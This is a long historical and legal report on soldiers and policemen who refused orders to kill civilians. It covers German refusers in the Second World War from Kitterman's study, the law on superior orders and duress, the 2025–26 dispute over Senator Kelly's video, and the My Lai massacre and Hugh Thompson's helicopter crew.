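# Soldiers Who Refused Orders to Kill Civilians

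## Orders to kill civilians and the duty to disobey them

In many wartime massacres, some of the soldiers or policemen present have declined to take part. Some time before February 1942, for example, an SS leader ordered a German police major at Sumy, in occupied Ukraine, to have his battalion shoot Jews. The major refused, asking to see a court's sentence against the victims, and refused again when the order was repeated. According to Kitterman's *Those Who Said "No!"*, a study of Germans who refused such orders, nobody punished him.

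This report covers how many men refused orders to kill civilians, what happened to them as a result, and what their refusal changed for the people they declined to shoot. Much of the evidence is German, and it includes the killing of unarmed prisoners of war as well as civilians. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, raise the newer question of who or what is left to refuse when a machine receives the order. Any answer depends on what counts as refusing and on what the law requires of the person who receives the order.

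### Refusal, evasion and intervention

Refusal means openly telling a superior that one will not carry out an order to kill. The Sumy major refused by plainly saying no to the SS leader who wanted the shooting. Evasion means avoiding the killing without openly refusing. Kitterman found that some men hid behind the trucks that had brought the victims so that no officer would pick them for the firing squad, while others "lost" their weapons or missed on purpose. Quietly arranging a transfer is also evasion.

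Intervention means acting to stop others from killing, whether or not one has orders to kill. In July 1942 Albert Battel, a lawyer serving as an army officer in the Polish town of Przemyśl, persuaded his commander to close the bridges over the river San to the SS and the Security Police. He and his unit then forced their way into the ghetto and took 80 to 100 Jews to the local army headquarters.

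Some cases are hard to classify. Kitterman lists as an evader an army officer who told Jewish captives to run while the man from the SD, the SS security service, was away, but by the definitions above that officer intervened. Refusing to shoot also did not always mean refusing any part in the crime. In November 1941 Nikolaus Hornig, a lieutenant in a police battalion, refused to shoot 780 Soviet prisoners of war. None of his men fired, but his unit still sealed off the outer perimeter of the killing site.

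The duty to disobey presupposes an order, and plenty of wartime killing happens without one. In March 2006 American soldiers left their checkpoint near Mahmudiyah, in Iraq, raped a fourteen-year-old girl and murdered her and her family. No superior had sent them. A comrade who objects to such a crime has no order to refuse, but he can try to stop it or report it. In other cases, an officer orders a killing on his own initiative. Kitterman describes a drunken officer who commanded two men to shoot twenty women and children they had met on a road, and drew his pistol when they refused. The two men raised their loaded rifles at him. The law on obedience applies to his order just as it does to an extermination policy from Berlin, but it offers much less guidance to a bystander at a crime like the one at Mahmudiyah.

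### Superior orders and paragraph 47

A soldier on trial for killing civilians may plead superior orders, the defence that he is not guilty because he was ordered to do it. Early in the twentieth century the British and American armies largely accepted this plea. Their manuals on the law of war blamed the commander for crimes committed on his orders, and both armies kept that position until 1944, when the Allies were already preparing to try Germans who would use the same defence.

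German law was stricter on paper. Paragraph 47 of the Military Penal Code dated from 1872 and remained in force throughout the Second World War. If carrying out an order broke the criminal law, the superior alone was responsible, unless the subordinate went beyond the order or knew that it aimed at a crime. In either case, the subordinate could be punished as an accomplice. To prove knowledge, a prosecutor had to show that the man actually knew the order's criminal aim, not just that a sensible person in his place would have known.

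In 1921, the German Supreme Court applied that test to two lieutenants from a submarine whose commander had sunk the *Llandovery Castle*, a Canadian hospital ship, and then ordered fire on the survivors' lifeboats. The judges held that the rule against killing shipwrecked people was so simple and widely known that the two officers could not have been in doubt about it, and sentenced each to four years in prison.

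Twenty years later the paragraph was still law, though Hitler's government had taken away much of its force in the east. A decree of May 1941, issued before the invasion of the Soviet Union, lifted the obligation to prosecute German soldiers for crimes against enemy civilians. A subordinate who knowingly obeyed a criminal order remained guilty under the code but had little reason to expect a trial. Soldiers who refused such orders could still cite the paragraph, and Hornig, a jurist, did so persistently in his own defence.

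Kitterman collected 85 German cases of men who refused to join in killing civilians or prisoners. Fifteen involved someone who regarded the executions as illegal, and knowledge of the law or regulations helped the refuser in only six. In 41 cases the man gave no reason. Because the collection covers only men who refused, it can't be used to estimate how many of those who obeyed had heard of paragraph 47, but it does suggest that most refusers did not rely on it.

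### Nuremberg and the manifestly unlawful order

Under Article 8 of the Charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which the Allies adopted in August 1945, an order from a government or a superior did not free a defendant from responsibility, though the judges could consider it when setting the punishment. Read literally, this ruled out the defence of superior orders altogether. The judges left some room for the defence in their 1946 judgment, writing that the true test was not whether an order existed but whether "moral choice was in fact possible". The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, kept that condition when it restated the Nuremberg principles in 1950.

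Nuremberg did not settle whether a soldier who honestly does not know that his order is unlawful can be punished for obeying it. Most armies and courts have since relied on the idea of the manifestly unlawful order, which is so obviously illegal to any ordinary person that obeying it is no excuse. The best-known image for this idea comes from the Kafr Qasim case, in which an Israeli military court wrote of a black flag flying over such an order.

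The International Committee of the Red Cross set out two rules on the subject in its 2005 study of customary law, which binds states through their general practice whether or not they have signed a treaty. Under Rule 154, "every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order." Under Rule 155, obedience does not relieve a subordinate of criminal responsibility if he knew that the act was unlawful, or should have known because it was manifestly unlawful. The second condition goes further than paragraph 47 did, because it makes a subordinate liable even if he did not know that the act was unlawful.

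Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, starts from the same principle but leaves more room for the defence. Superior orders can excuse a defendant, provided that he meets three conditions together:

1. he was under a legal obligation to obey;
2. he did not know that the order was unlawful;
3. the order was not manifestly unlawful.

Article 33 of the Rome Statute treats orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as always manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence of superior orders survives chiefly for war crimes. Some international lawyers, including Paola Gaeta, have criticised this as a retreat from Nuremberg, where an order could only reduce the sentence. The case for the compromise is that a private seldom has the information to check his officer's reasoning. An army could not function if every private insisted on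 checking, and a court that jailed a private for an honest and reasonable mistake would be punishing the wrong man.

The manifest illegality test applies more clearly to some kinds of order than to others. No further intelligence could make it lawful to shoot unarmed villagers lined up at a ditch. An order to bomb a building is harder to judge. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, but it allows some civilian deaths in an attack on a military target if they are not excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker expects. The pilot may not know who is inside the building or how much military value the target has. The duty to disobey is therefore clearest in a massacre at close range, and it weakens as the decision depends more on information that only the commander has.

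States also differ on when a soldier may disobey an order. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, contrast the United States, where a soldier may disobey only if the act is clearly unlawful, with Germany, where an order must also be compatible with human dignity and serve a military purpose. The German rule comes from the Soldiers' Act of 1956, under which a soldier is not guilty of disobedience if he ignores an order that violates human dignity, and must not follow one that would make him commit a crime.

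### Duress

Duress is a threat of death or serious harm that leaves a person no reasonable choice but to commit the act. Defendants often plead it together with superior orders, the claim that a soldier trusted, or had to trust, his officer's right to command. A soldier who pleads duress claims that he acted out of fear, and he may admit that he knew the order was criminal. If a captain orders a corporal to shoot prisoners but does not threaten him, the corporal acts under orders but not under duress. A farmer whom rebels force at gunpoint to kill his neighbour acts under duress, though the rebels hold no rank over him.

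After the war, German defendants called this plea *Befehlsnotstand*, the claim that refusing an order would have put their own life or body in danger. Legal systems disagree on whether such a threat can ever excuse killing innocent people. Article 31 of the Rome Statute allows the defence if the threat was imminent, the accused acted reasonably to avoid it and he did not intend a greater harm than the one he feared. American courts-martial do not allow it for the killing of an innocent person, and the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled similarly in the Erdemović case. In some courts, then, the kind of threat that Nuremberg's phrase about moral choice seems to cover may only shorten a sentence.

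### The American dispute over illegal orders

The United States has not joined the Rome Statute, and its soldiers answer to the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Under that code the offence is disobeying a *lawful* order, so refusing an unlawful one is not an offence. In practice, it can be hard to prove that an order was unlawful. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, which sets out how military courts apply the code, a court infers that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys it at his own risk. The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Soldiers who obey an unlawful order have a defence unless they knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. Many orders are neither plainly lawful nor plainly criminal, and these are safer to obey, because a military judge decides whether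 they were lawful only afterwards.

In November 2025 this doctrine became the subject of a national dispute. Six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, published a 90-second video telling serving troops that they could refuse illegal orders. The six were Senators Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly and Representatives Jason Crow, Chris Deluzio, Maggie Goodlander and Chrissy Houlahan (Military Times, *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Kelly's punishment for unlawful orders video*, 2026). They did not name a particular order. But at the time, American forces were striking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the government accused of carrying drugs, and the head of US Southern Command and allies including Britain had questioned whether the strikes were legal (Cole, *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish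 Mark Kelly*, CNN, 2026). The administration was also in court over its use of the National Guard in American cities.

President Donald Trump accused the lawmakers of sedition "punishable by DEATH". He later told Fox News that he was not threatening death but thought they were in serious trouble, according to the Czech public television report *Soudce zablokoval snahu Pentagonu degradovat Kellyho kvůli videovzkazu vojákům* (ČT24). Federal prosecutors in Washington then tried to indict all six. ČT24, citing Reuters, attributes to an unnamed source that the charge was interference with the loyalty, morale or discipline of the armed forces. On 10 February 2026 a grand jury declined to indict them, a rare outcome.

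The government had a second way to act against Kelly, a retired Navy captain who draws a military pension. According to Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Kelly was the only one of the six who had formally retired from the military and so was under the Pentagon's jurisdiction. On 5 January Hegseth censured him and began proceedings to lower his retired rank and pay. Kelly sued. On 12 February Judge Richard Leon, a George W. Bush appointee, blocked the punishment in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Courts allow the military to restrict what serving soldiers say; in 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the court-martial of an Army captain who had refused to train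 Special Forces medics and had publicly criticised the Vietnam War. But Leon wrote that no court had ever extended those restrictions to retired personnel.

The government appealed, and the other five lawmakers filed a friend-of-the-court brief, the *Brief for Amici Curiae Representative Maggie Goodlander, Representative Jason Crow* (2026). At the hearing on 7 May, the Justice Department's lawyer conceded that Kelly had never told anyone to disobey *lawful* orders. The lawyer argued that Hegseth had inferred this meaning from a pattern of public statements. Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said 'disobey lawful orders'* reports the exchange at length. Two of the three judges pressed the lawyer hard. Judge Florence Pan called the right to disobey illegal orders a textbook example that West Point and the Naval Academy teach. The third judge, Karen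 Henderson, seemed more sympathetic to the government.

In mid-September the injunction was still in force and the appeal still open, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026). RadarOnline is a tabloid, but its account fits the earlier court record. On 12 November Trump again demanded to know whether the six would face charges, according to *Fuming Trump resurrects demand for 'Seditious Six' Dem lawmakers to be charged* (2026) in Raw Story, which is openly hostile to him. A week later the lawmakers said at a Washington press conference that they stood by the video. By then a federal prosecutor had also sent Slotkin a letter, but Fox 2 Detroit's *Elissa Slotkin, DOJ attorney clash in latest dispute over oversight remarks* (2026) shows that it concerned her later comments about congressional investigations.

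The litigation has been about who may talk about the duty to disobey. Leon's ruling rested on Kelly's freedom of speech and did not address whether any particular boat strike was lawful. Slotkin (2026), in *It's been 1-year since we made a 90-second video*, describes the video as "simply restating the law", which is a fair description of its sentence about refusing illegal orders. But under the same law, a soldier who refuses an order that is not plainly criminal does so at his own risk.

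## The helicopter crew at My Lai

On 16 March 1968 soldiers of Charlie Company, an American infantry unit, killed several hundred unarmed people in and around a Vietnamese hamlet that US Army maps called My Lai 4. During the killing a small observation helicopter landed between some of the troops and a group of villagers, and its crew got the villagers out alive. The pilot was Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, with Glenn Andreotta as crew chief and Lawrence Colburn as door gunner. The three men intervened rather than refused an order, since nobody had ordered them to kill anyone. The soldiers who did refuse at My Lai were on the ground, and their names are much less familiar.

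Lieutenant General William Peers, whom the Army appointed in November 1969 to examine how its earlier investigations had gone wrong, produced the fullest account of the morning. His report, the U.S. Army's *Report of the Department of the Army Review of the Preliminary Investigations*, includes about 20,000 pages of testimony from more than 350 witnesses. Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report* reprints his chapters on the massacre and its concealment. Six officers in key positions refused to answer his questions and others lied to him, so he had to reconstruct times and numbers.

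### What Captain Medina ordered

Charlie Company belonged to Task Force Barker, a battalion-sized force under Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker. The task force was hunting a battalion of the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, around the village of Son My, which included My Lai 4. The company had lost men without fighting that battalion directly. On 25 February it stumbled into a minefield that killed three men and wounded a dozen, and on 14 March a booby trap killed a popular sergeant, George Cox, according to PBS.

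On 15 March Barker's staff told the company commanders that most people in Son My were Viet Cong or sympathisers, and that most civilians would have left for market by seven the next morning. Barker ordered the commanders to burn the houses, kill the livestock and destroy the food. He gave no instructions about any civilians they might find. Captain Ernest Medina then briefed Charlie Company.

What Medina told his men about killing the inhabitants is still disputed. *The My Lai Massacre and Its Cover-up* (Goldstein, Marshall and Schwartz, 1976) reprints the chapter in which Peers weighed the testimony. Peers considered the evidence that Medina had ordered the hamlet destroyed conclusive. He found the evidence on killing the inhabitants "less explicit but equally convincing." He concluded that a significant number of the men came away with little doubt that anyone still in My Lai 4 was the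 enemy, and that their job was to destroy the enemy. William Lloyd of the 1st Platoon said they knew they were supposed to kill everyone in the village. James Bergthold, of the same platoon, said that Medina had not told them to, but that he had heard other men talking as if they were supposed to. Medina testified that he had spoken only of the Viet Cong battalion.

Others have remembered harsher words. An officer defending one of the accused said that the orders were to shoot anything that moved, according to a press report republished by the Pulitzer Center. A defence witness at the later trial of Lieutenant William Calley, who led the 1st Platoon, recalled an instruction to destroy everything "walking, crawling or growing", according to *My Lai Massacre*, an archived encyclopedia article. Both men were defending someone who claimed to have obeyed orders. Ronald Ridenhour, the veteran whose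 letter later exposed the massacre, wrote that the task force's mission was to destroy the place and all its inhabitants, in a passage quoted by American Heritage. Taylor (2010), in *The Massacre at My Khe 4*, blames careless research for the claim that any such order existed. Reason's *Three Heroes at My Lai* calls it doubtful that Medina directly ordered the killing of civilians, but holds him responsible for letting it go on for hours.

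Peers's reading fits the testimony best because it explains how men who heard the same briefing could disagree about whether it contained an order to kill everyone. The dispute also affects who counts as a refuser. If Medina ordered the company to kill the inhabitants, every man who held his fire was disobeying him. Otherwise, a man who held his fire was only declining to join in, unless another officer had told him to shoot. At least one officer, Calley, directly ordered men to fire on people who were already under guard.

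### What the crew saw

Artillery shelled the edge of My Lai 4 from 7.24, the first troops landed at 7.30, and the 1st and 2nd Platoons entered the hamlet at about 7.50. Nobody fired on them then or later in the day. The 2nd Platoon, under Lieutenant Stephen Brooks, began killing at once. Its men called to families in their home-made bomb shelters, shot most of those who came out, and threw grenades in at those who did not. The 1st Platoon killed some people as it advanced and rounded up others, mostly women and children. Between 8.45 and 9.00 its men shot 20 to 50 of them in the rice paddies south of the hamlet. In the next 15 minutes they shot a larger group, 70 to 80 people, in a ditch to the east.

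Thompson's crew missed most of this. Their OH-23 helicopter had three seats and flew low, with two gunships in support. Colburn told the broadcaster Democracy Now! in 2006 that their job was to draw enemy fire and so reveal the enemy's position. Early in the morning they shot at an armed man and missed. At about 8.10 they cornered two suspects, whom Colonel Oran Henderson, the brigade commander, picked up in his own helicopter. They then found a store of mortar ammunition on a hill and left to refuel. They did not return to My Lai until after 8.45.

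Before leaving, the crew had watched women, children and old people walking out of the village and assumed they were going to market. When the crew returned, they found the same people dead on the road and in the ditches. Thompson tried to work out what had killed them. The artillery had stopped long before, and Colburn said that the gunships overhead were not firing on villagers.

According to Peers's reconstruction, the crew next came to the ditch east of the hamlet, where Andreotta noticed that some of the people were still alive. Thompson landed beside it between 9.15 and 9.30 and asked a sergeant whether he could help the wounded. The sergeant replied that the only way to help them was to kill them, and Thompson thought he was joking. As the helicopter took off, Andreotta saw a sergeant shooting into the ditch. Several soldiers testified that Thompson had also spoken to Calley there,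 though Thompson did not remember it. Digital History reprints testimony in which Thompson said that the crew had by then asked for help three times, and that people had been killed each time.

Thompson's radio made things worse because he could speak only to the crew of the lower gunship, who passed his words to the crew of the higher one, who passed them to Barker's headquarters. He had marked some wounded villagers with smoke and asked for soldiers to help them. At about 9.45 the higher crew reported eight or nine bodies with military equipment, and Barker sent Medina to collect the equipment. On the way, Medina's artillery observer believed, somebody in the party shot a woman who was running away. Medina then killed a woman himself while Thompson's crew watched from the air. Colburn said that Medina kicked her, stepped back and shot her, and that this was when the crew understood who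 was doing the killing. Medina admitted shooting her but claimed he thought she was carrying a grenade, according to the ABA Journal's *Sept. 5, 1969*. Colburn remembered her death as coming before the landing at the ditch. Whichever came first, Thompson's request for help seems to have brought Medina to the spot.

### The bunker and the child

Soon afterwards Andreotta saw faces in an earthen bunker east of the hamlet, and a squad of American soldiers approaching it. The crew thought the people inside had about thirty seconds to live. Thompson landed between the bunker and the soldiers. Colburn testified to Peers that Thompson told the crew to fire back at the troops if they shot at the villagers while he was getting them out.

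Thompson then walked over to a lieutenant, who outranked him, and asked for help with the women and children in the bunker. The lieutenant answered that nothing but a hand grenade would clear it, so Thompson told him to hold his men back. In 1969 Thompson picked Calley out of a line-up as this lieutenant, but Peers thought the lieutenant was probably Brooks.

Later versions of the scene are more dramatic. William Eckhardt, the chief prosecutor in the My Lai cases, says on Famous Trials that Thompson aimed his guns at the Americans and threatened to shoot them if they killed another Vietnamese. According to a documentary excerpted by Democracy Now!, Thompson ordered his gunner to aim at the soldiers. In 2006, Colburn said only that he thought Thompson had warned the lieutenant to his face. There is better evidence for the instruction to the crew than for the threat. The lieutenant's men stayed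 where they were, and nobody fired.

Thompson coaxed the people out with gestures. Peers put their number at 12 to 16, including one or two old men and several women and children, while Colburn remembered nine or ten. The OH-23 had no room for any of them, so Thompson called down the pilot of the lower gunship, Warrant Officer Millians, who made two or three trips to carry them to a safe stretch of road southwest of the hamlet. One of the villagers, Pham Thi Nhanh, said years later that she had been terrified the Americans would drop them into the sea.

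The crew flew back to the ditch, where something was still moving. Andreotta waded in among the bodies and handed a small boy up to Colburn. Others were still alive, but the helicopter could take only the boy, who had to ride on Andreotta's lap. They took him to a hospital in the town of Quang Ngai. Colburn guessed that the boy was four or five, but learned when they met again in 2001 that he had been eight.

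### The men who would not shoot

About 200 soldiers from Charlie Company and Bravo Company entered the village that day, according to Public Seminar's *The Whistleblowers of the My Lai Massacre*, so Charlie Company probably had around a hundred men there. Reason's estimate that half of the soldiers took part in the crimes and half stood aside can only be a rough guess. Peers wrote that many men in both companies had committed no crime, but he did not count them, and they must have included men who were never told to shoot. Only a handful of open refusals are documented.

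Most of the refusals at My Lai took place at the ditch. Robert Maples, a machine gunner, refused an order to fire on the people in it. According to Digital History, he kept refusing while his officer aimed a weapon at him. The officer did not shoot. James Dursi, who had been guarding villagers, testified at Calley's trial that he also refused to fire into the ditch, and Harry Stanley later described refusing the same order. None of the three was court-martialed for refusing. Their refusals did not save the people in the ditch, because other men did the shooting.

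In the 2nd Platoon, Sergeant Michael Bernhardt took no part in the killing. He later told others he meant to write to his congressman, and Medina advised him to wait until the Army had finished investigating. On 18 March Medina told the company not to discuss the operation except with investigators. Peers noted that enlisted men had reason to fear retaliation if they reported what they had seen.

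Private Herbert Carter, of the 1st Platoon, is harder to classify. He left My Lai with a bullet wound in his foot and was the company's only casualty that day. The documentary that Democracy Now! excerpted presents the wound as deliberate, a way of getting out of the massacre, and Ridenhour had heard the same story from members of the company. If so, it was evasion. Peers concluded that Carter had shot himself by accident while clearing a jammed pistol. Members of his squad said a soldier had been using the pistol to kill wounded villagers. The timing supports Peers's conclusion, because a helicopter evacuated Carter at 10.25, when his platoon had already finished most of its killing.

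Other soldiers may have had doubts without acting on them. Lieutenant Jeffrey LaCross, who led the 3rd Platoon, tried to reach Medina by radio that morning. His medic testified that LaCross wanted to know the reason for all the killing, but LaCross told Peers that he had wanted to report some men running away. His platoon also killed people. One former soldier told Stars and Stripes that "we all knew it was wrong", although Peers found that many men in the brigade lacked adequate training in how to respond to a plainly illegal order.

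### What set the crew apart

The view from the air helped Thompson understand what was happening, because he could see separate groups of bodies that a man inside the hamlet might come upon one at a time. But Henderson and Barker also circled My Lai that morning. Henderson admitted seeing six to eight dead civilians, while his radio operator, in the same helicopter, counted 35 to 40 bodies. Peers concluded that anyone who flew over below 1,000 feet could have seen many dead civilians.

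Thompson also answered to a different commander. The Army's rules required soldiers to report war crimes to their commanding officer but were unclear about what to do if he was involved. Charlie Company's commander was Medina. Thompson could complain to his aviation unit, which had done none of the killing on the ground. Being under a different commander was not enough by itself either. Two Army journalists, the photographer Ronald Haeberle and the reporter Jay Roberts, accompanied the troops but were not under Barker's command. They saw many of the killings and reported none of them. Several soldiers who were tearing at a girl's blouse stopped when they noticed Haeberle taking pictures, but soldiers then killed the group of women and children she was with.

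The crew could also back up their demand. They had machine guns and a radio with which they could call in a nearby gunship to carry people away. They had not sat through Medina's briefing, and they could leave after the confrontation. A private who pointed his rifle at an officer beside the ditch would have been surrounded by that officer's men and would have had to live among them for weeks afterward. These advantages did not make Thompson land, but they allowed a warrant officer to give orders to a lieutenant and survive.

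### What stopped the killing

Officers gave three orders to stop or limit the killing that morning. People sometimes credit the crew with ending the massacre, but the evidence linking Thompson to these orders is stronger for some than for others.

Between 9.15 and 9.30 Medina radioed Brooks to stop the killing. By then the 2nd Platoon had moved to Binh Tay, a smaller hamlet just to the north, where its men were raping and killing. The men obeyed promptly, and 50 to 60 surviving villagers walked away unharmed. Peers could not establish why Medina gave the order. He thought Medina might have been reacting to what he saw inside My Lai 4, but could not explain why in that case the other platoons went on killing until at least 10.15. Thompson was at the ditch at about this time and had not yet complained to anyone at base.

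Between 10.30 and 10.45 Major Charles Calhoun, Barker's operations officer, told Medina to stop the killing. Medina assumed the helicopter pilot had reported him for shooting the woman. Calhoun agreed that he had given such an order but was unclear about when and why, so Thompson's role in prompting it is an inference. The 1st Platoon had already finished its sweep through the hamlet.

At around 11.45, as Charlie Company broke for lunch, Calhoun passed on an order from Barker that there be no unnecessary killing. Peers attributed this one to Thompson's complaint, which had just reached Barker. The record therefore directly credits the crew with saving the people from the bunker and the boy from the ditch, between 10 and 17 in all. Medina's order to Brooks saved more people than that, which suggests that he could have saved many more by giving it at eight o'clock.

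Counts of the dead differ because they cover different places. Peers used only American testimony and found that Charlie Company had killed at least 175 to 200 people. The Army's Criminal Investigation Division compared the population of My Lai 4 before and after the operation and arrived at 347, which leaves out Binh Tay, the other small hamlets nearby and anyone visiting that morning. Public Seminar's figure of 504 covers the killings by both Charlie and Bravo companies. A platoon of Bravo Company killed as many as 90 people in the hamlet of My Khe 4, less than two miles from My Lai 4. Taylor says most histories have treated these killings as a minor part of the My Lai story.

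### The complaint and the cover-up

Shortly before noon Thompson returned to base and reported the killing to Major Frederic Watke, who commanded his aviation company. Eckhardt has described Thompson as in tears and pounding on a table. Other pilots and crewmen supported his account, and some put the dead at more than 100. Watke took the complaint to Barker, who commanded the accused force. Barker later told him that he could find nothing to substantiate it. Watke believed that Barker was lying, but waited until ten that night to tell his own superior.

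Meanwhile, Major General Samuel Koster, the division commander, had cancelled the only attempt to look at the bodies. That afternoon Henderson ordered Charlie Company to go back through My Lai 4 and count the dead civilians by age, sex and cause of death. Medina objected that it was late and that the area might be mined. Koster overheard the exchange on the radio and called off the search, although Medina had just told him that 20 to 28 civilians were dead.

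Thompson's complaint reached Koster in a weaker form at about noon the next day. The general who delivered it said he had understood the main problem to be a quarrel between aviators and infantry after civilians were caught in crossfire. Koster assigned Henderson to investigate. On 18 March Henderson interviewed Thompson, Colburn and another pilot without putting them under oath or taking written statements. He then gathered 30 to 40 men of Charlie Company, praised their performance and asked them as a group whether they knew of anyone killing civilians. A sergeant he questioned individually answered "no comment", and Henderson did not pursue it.

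In his two-page written report of 24 April, Henderson stated that artillery and crossfire had accidentally killed 20 civilians. He dismissed Vietnamese reports of a massacre as propaganda and did not mention Thompson. Thompson had also told a chaplain, who told the division's senior chaplain, but that had no effect. Peers believed that any serious questioning at the time would have brought out the truth, because so many witnesses were eager to talk. Instead, General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, sent both companies his congratulations.

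### Exposure and trials

Ridenhour, rather than the crew's complaint, brought the massacre to light a year later. He had not been at My Lai but had heard about it from men in Charlie Company, and on 29 March 1969 he wrote to President Richard Nixon, the secretary of defense and other leaders. Goldstein and colleagues doubt that the Army would have investigated its own cover-up without his letter. In June Thompson identified Calley in a line-up, and on 5 September the Army charged Calley with killing 109 civilians. The public learned the basic facts on 13 November, when 30 newspapers printed an article by the reporter Seymour Hersh. Eyewitness accounts and some of Haeberle's photographs followed a week later. By the end of the month the Army had appointed Peers to examine "the nature and scope of the original Army investigations", according to instructions quoted in the U.S. Army's *Peers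 Inquiry*.

Peers listed 30 people who had taken part in the crimes or in concealing them. Courts-martial tried four of them and convicted only Calley, acquitting Medina in September 1971 and Henderson that December. The Army dropped its charges against twelve others on the list. It also charged nine men who were not on the list, two of whom were tried and acquitted. The Army dropped the murder charge against Lieutenant Thomas Willingham, the platoon leader at My Khe 4, for lack of evidence. It demoted Koster by one rank and revoked one of his medals.

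Calley argued that he had followed orders. The court-martial found him guilty in March 1971 of murdering at least 22 people and sentenced him to life. The military appeal courts upheld the conviction, judging his defence by whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known the order was unlawful. The Army shortened the sentence to 20 years and then to ten. A federal judge overturned the conviction in September 1974, and Calley left custody on bond that November. An appeal court restored the conviction in 1975, but Calley remained free on parole.

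### How the Army treated the crew

Andreotta died in combat about three weeks after My Lai. Thompson stayed in the Army, where fellow soldiers shunned him for years. He received death threats, and a congressman, who Colburn believed was Mendel Rivers, said Thompson was the only American who deserved punishment over My Lai. According to the documentary, Thompson refused a Distinguished Flying Cross in 1969 because he thought the Army was trying to keep him quiet.

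In 1998, thirty years after the massacre, the Army awarded Thompson, Colburn and, posthumously, Andreotta the Soldier's Medal, its highest award for bravery outside conflict with an enemy. Thompson and Colburn went back to Vietnam and met some of the people they had flown out, along with their children. Thompson died of cancer in January 2006, aged 62, with Colburn at his bedside.

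## How German soldiers and policemen refused

Only a handful of men openly refused at My Lai, too few to show which ways of refusing tended to work. After the Second World War, West German prosecutors recorded many more refusals, usually while investigating men who had taken part in the killing. The historian David Kitterman used their files in a 1988 study to test the common belief that a German who refused to shoot civilians put his own life, or his family, in danger.

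### The Ludwigsburg files

Most of the records come from Ludwigsburg, near Stuttgart, where the West German states set up a joint office to investigate Nazi crimes. Kitterman counted a case whenever one or more people refused to take part in killing civilians or Soviet prisoners of war, so his 85 cases involve somewhat more than 85 refusers. They ranged from enlisted men to generals and served in the army, the police, the Waffen-SS (the fighting arm of the SS), the SD and even the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile units whose main task was to kill. A few were Nazi Party officials. For each case, Kitterman recorded the man's branch of service, his orders, any legal knowledge he relied on, his reasons, his method and the consequences.

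Herbert Jäger's 1967 book, written in German, analysed 103 cases and dealt largely with the consequences of refusing. Kitterman also examined why and how men refused. At least 24 of his cases are missing from Jäger's book, 15 of them because prosecutors investigated them only after it came out. Together the two studies cover at least 127 separate cases, but up to 61 could appear in both, so their similar findings don't independently confirm each other.

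Both studies depend heavily on memory. Kitterman's main source for most of the cases he describes at length is testimony from between 1955 and 1964, usually by the refuser himself. A former police officer had an obvious interest in remembering that he had refused. But his testimony also hurt former comrades whose defense was that nobody could have refused, so their lawyers had a reason to attack it. Kitterman says witnesses and documents verified the cases, often in great detail, but the support in his footnotes varies a good deal from case to case.

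### What the men did

Kitterman sorted the methods into nine groups. The figures add up to 112 because one case can fall under several.

| Method | Cases |
|---|---|
| Refused outright, with no other method on record | 48 |
| Asked for a transfer, resisted one, or resigned | 13 |
| Refused and protested or reported to superiors | 10 |
| Said that executions were not their unit's job | 10 |
| Refused on grounds of conscience, religion or morals | 8 |
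| Evaded the task | 8 |
| Refused on legal grounds or cited an official exemption | 6 |
| Cited damage to their health or state of mind | 5 |
| Used economic arguments or threatened force | 4 |

The first group is large partly because the records are thin. A witness in 1960 might remember that a lieutenant said no but not how he put it. The other 37 cases account for 64 entries, so men who did more than say no often tried more than one thing.

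Men asked to leave the Einsatzgruppen, guard duty in concentration camps, and posts as doctors, some of them repeatedly. One resigned from the Gestapo. Several asked to join combat units, because it was hard to accuse a man who volunteered for the front of cowardice or being soft on the regime's enemies. Others successfully resisted transfers to units where they expected to have to kill.

Some men argued that executions were somebody else's job. Soldiers at the front said they were not "butchers" or "hangmen" for the SD, and policemen and civil servants said the task lay outside their duties. A superior could accept this argument, too, without admitting that anything was wrong with the killing, so it gave him a reason to find other men but not to call the killing off.

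Even the SS accepted health as an excuse, and its regulations allowed a man to leave a firing squad if he could show psychological damage. Some men pretended to be mad or deliberately made themselves useless. Among those who cited conscience, one said he could not kill women and children because he had a wife and children of his own, and three would not shoot defenceless people. The four cases in the last group include the two men who aimed their rifles at a drunken officer, and people who argued that killing Jewish workers would hurt the economy. Kitterman also mentions whole units that refused together, and men who exchanged prisoners or Jews for wounded German soldiers.

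The count of eight evasions is probably too low. Kitterman counted transfers separately, although some of them were also evasions. A man who aimed wide or walked past a hiding place with women and children in it also left little for a witness to notice, whereas a superior usually heard an open refusal.

### The reasons they gave

The files record no reason in 41 cases. They mention conscience, religion or common humanity in 23, and in 15 the man thought the executions illegal. Seven cases involved a fear that the shootings would cause emotional harm, and in another seven the man felt that such work was not part of the role of a soldier or professional policeman. In two he thought the murders politically disadvantageous. One man could not go through with the shooting because a Jew in the line, who knew him personally, pleaded with him to shoot straight.

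Many more men had moral or legal objections than raised them when they refused. Conscience was a reason for refusing in 23 cases, but men appealed to it in only eight, and the gap was similar for legal objections. Some men may have thought a superior was more likely to grant a transfer request than to accept the argument that the killings were murder. Conscience may also have come to mind more easily in 1960, when it was the most creditable reason a witness could give.

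### Why most of them were officers

Officers account for 57 of the 85 cases, about two-thirds, although they were a small minority of the men in uniform. In Jäger's study the share was about half. Kitterman's explanation is that officers were more familiar with military and SS law and the chain of command, and understood how to obstruct an order from inside the system.

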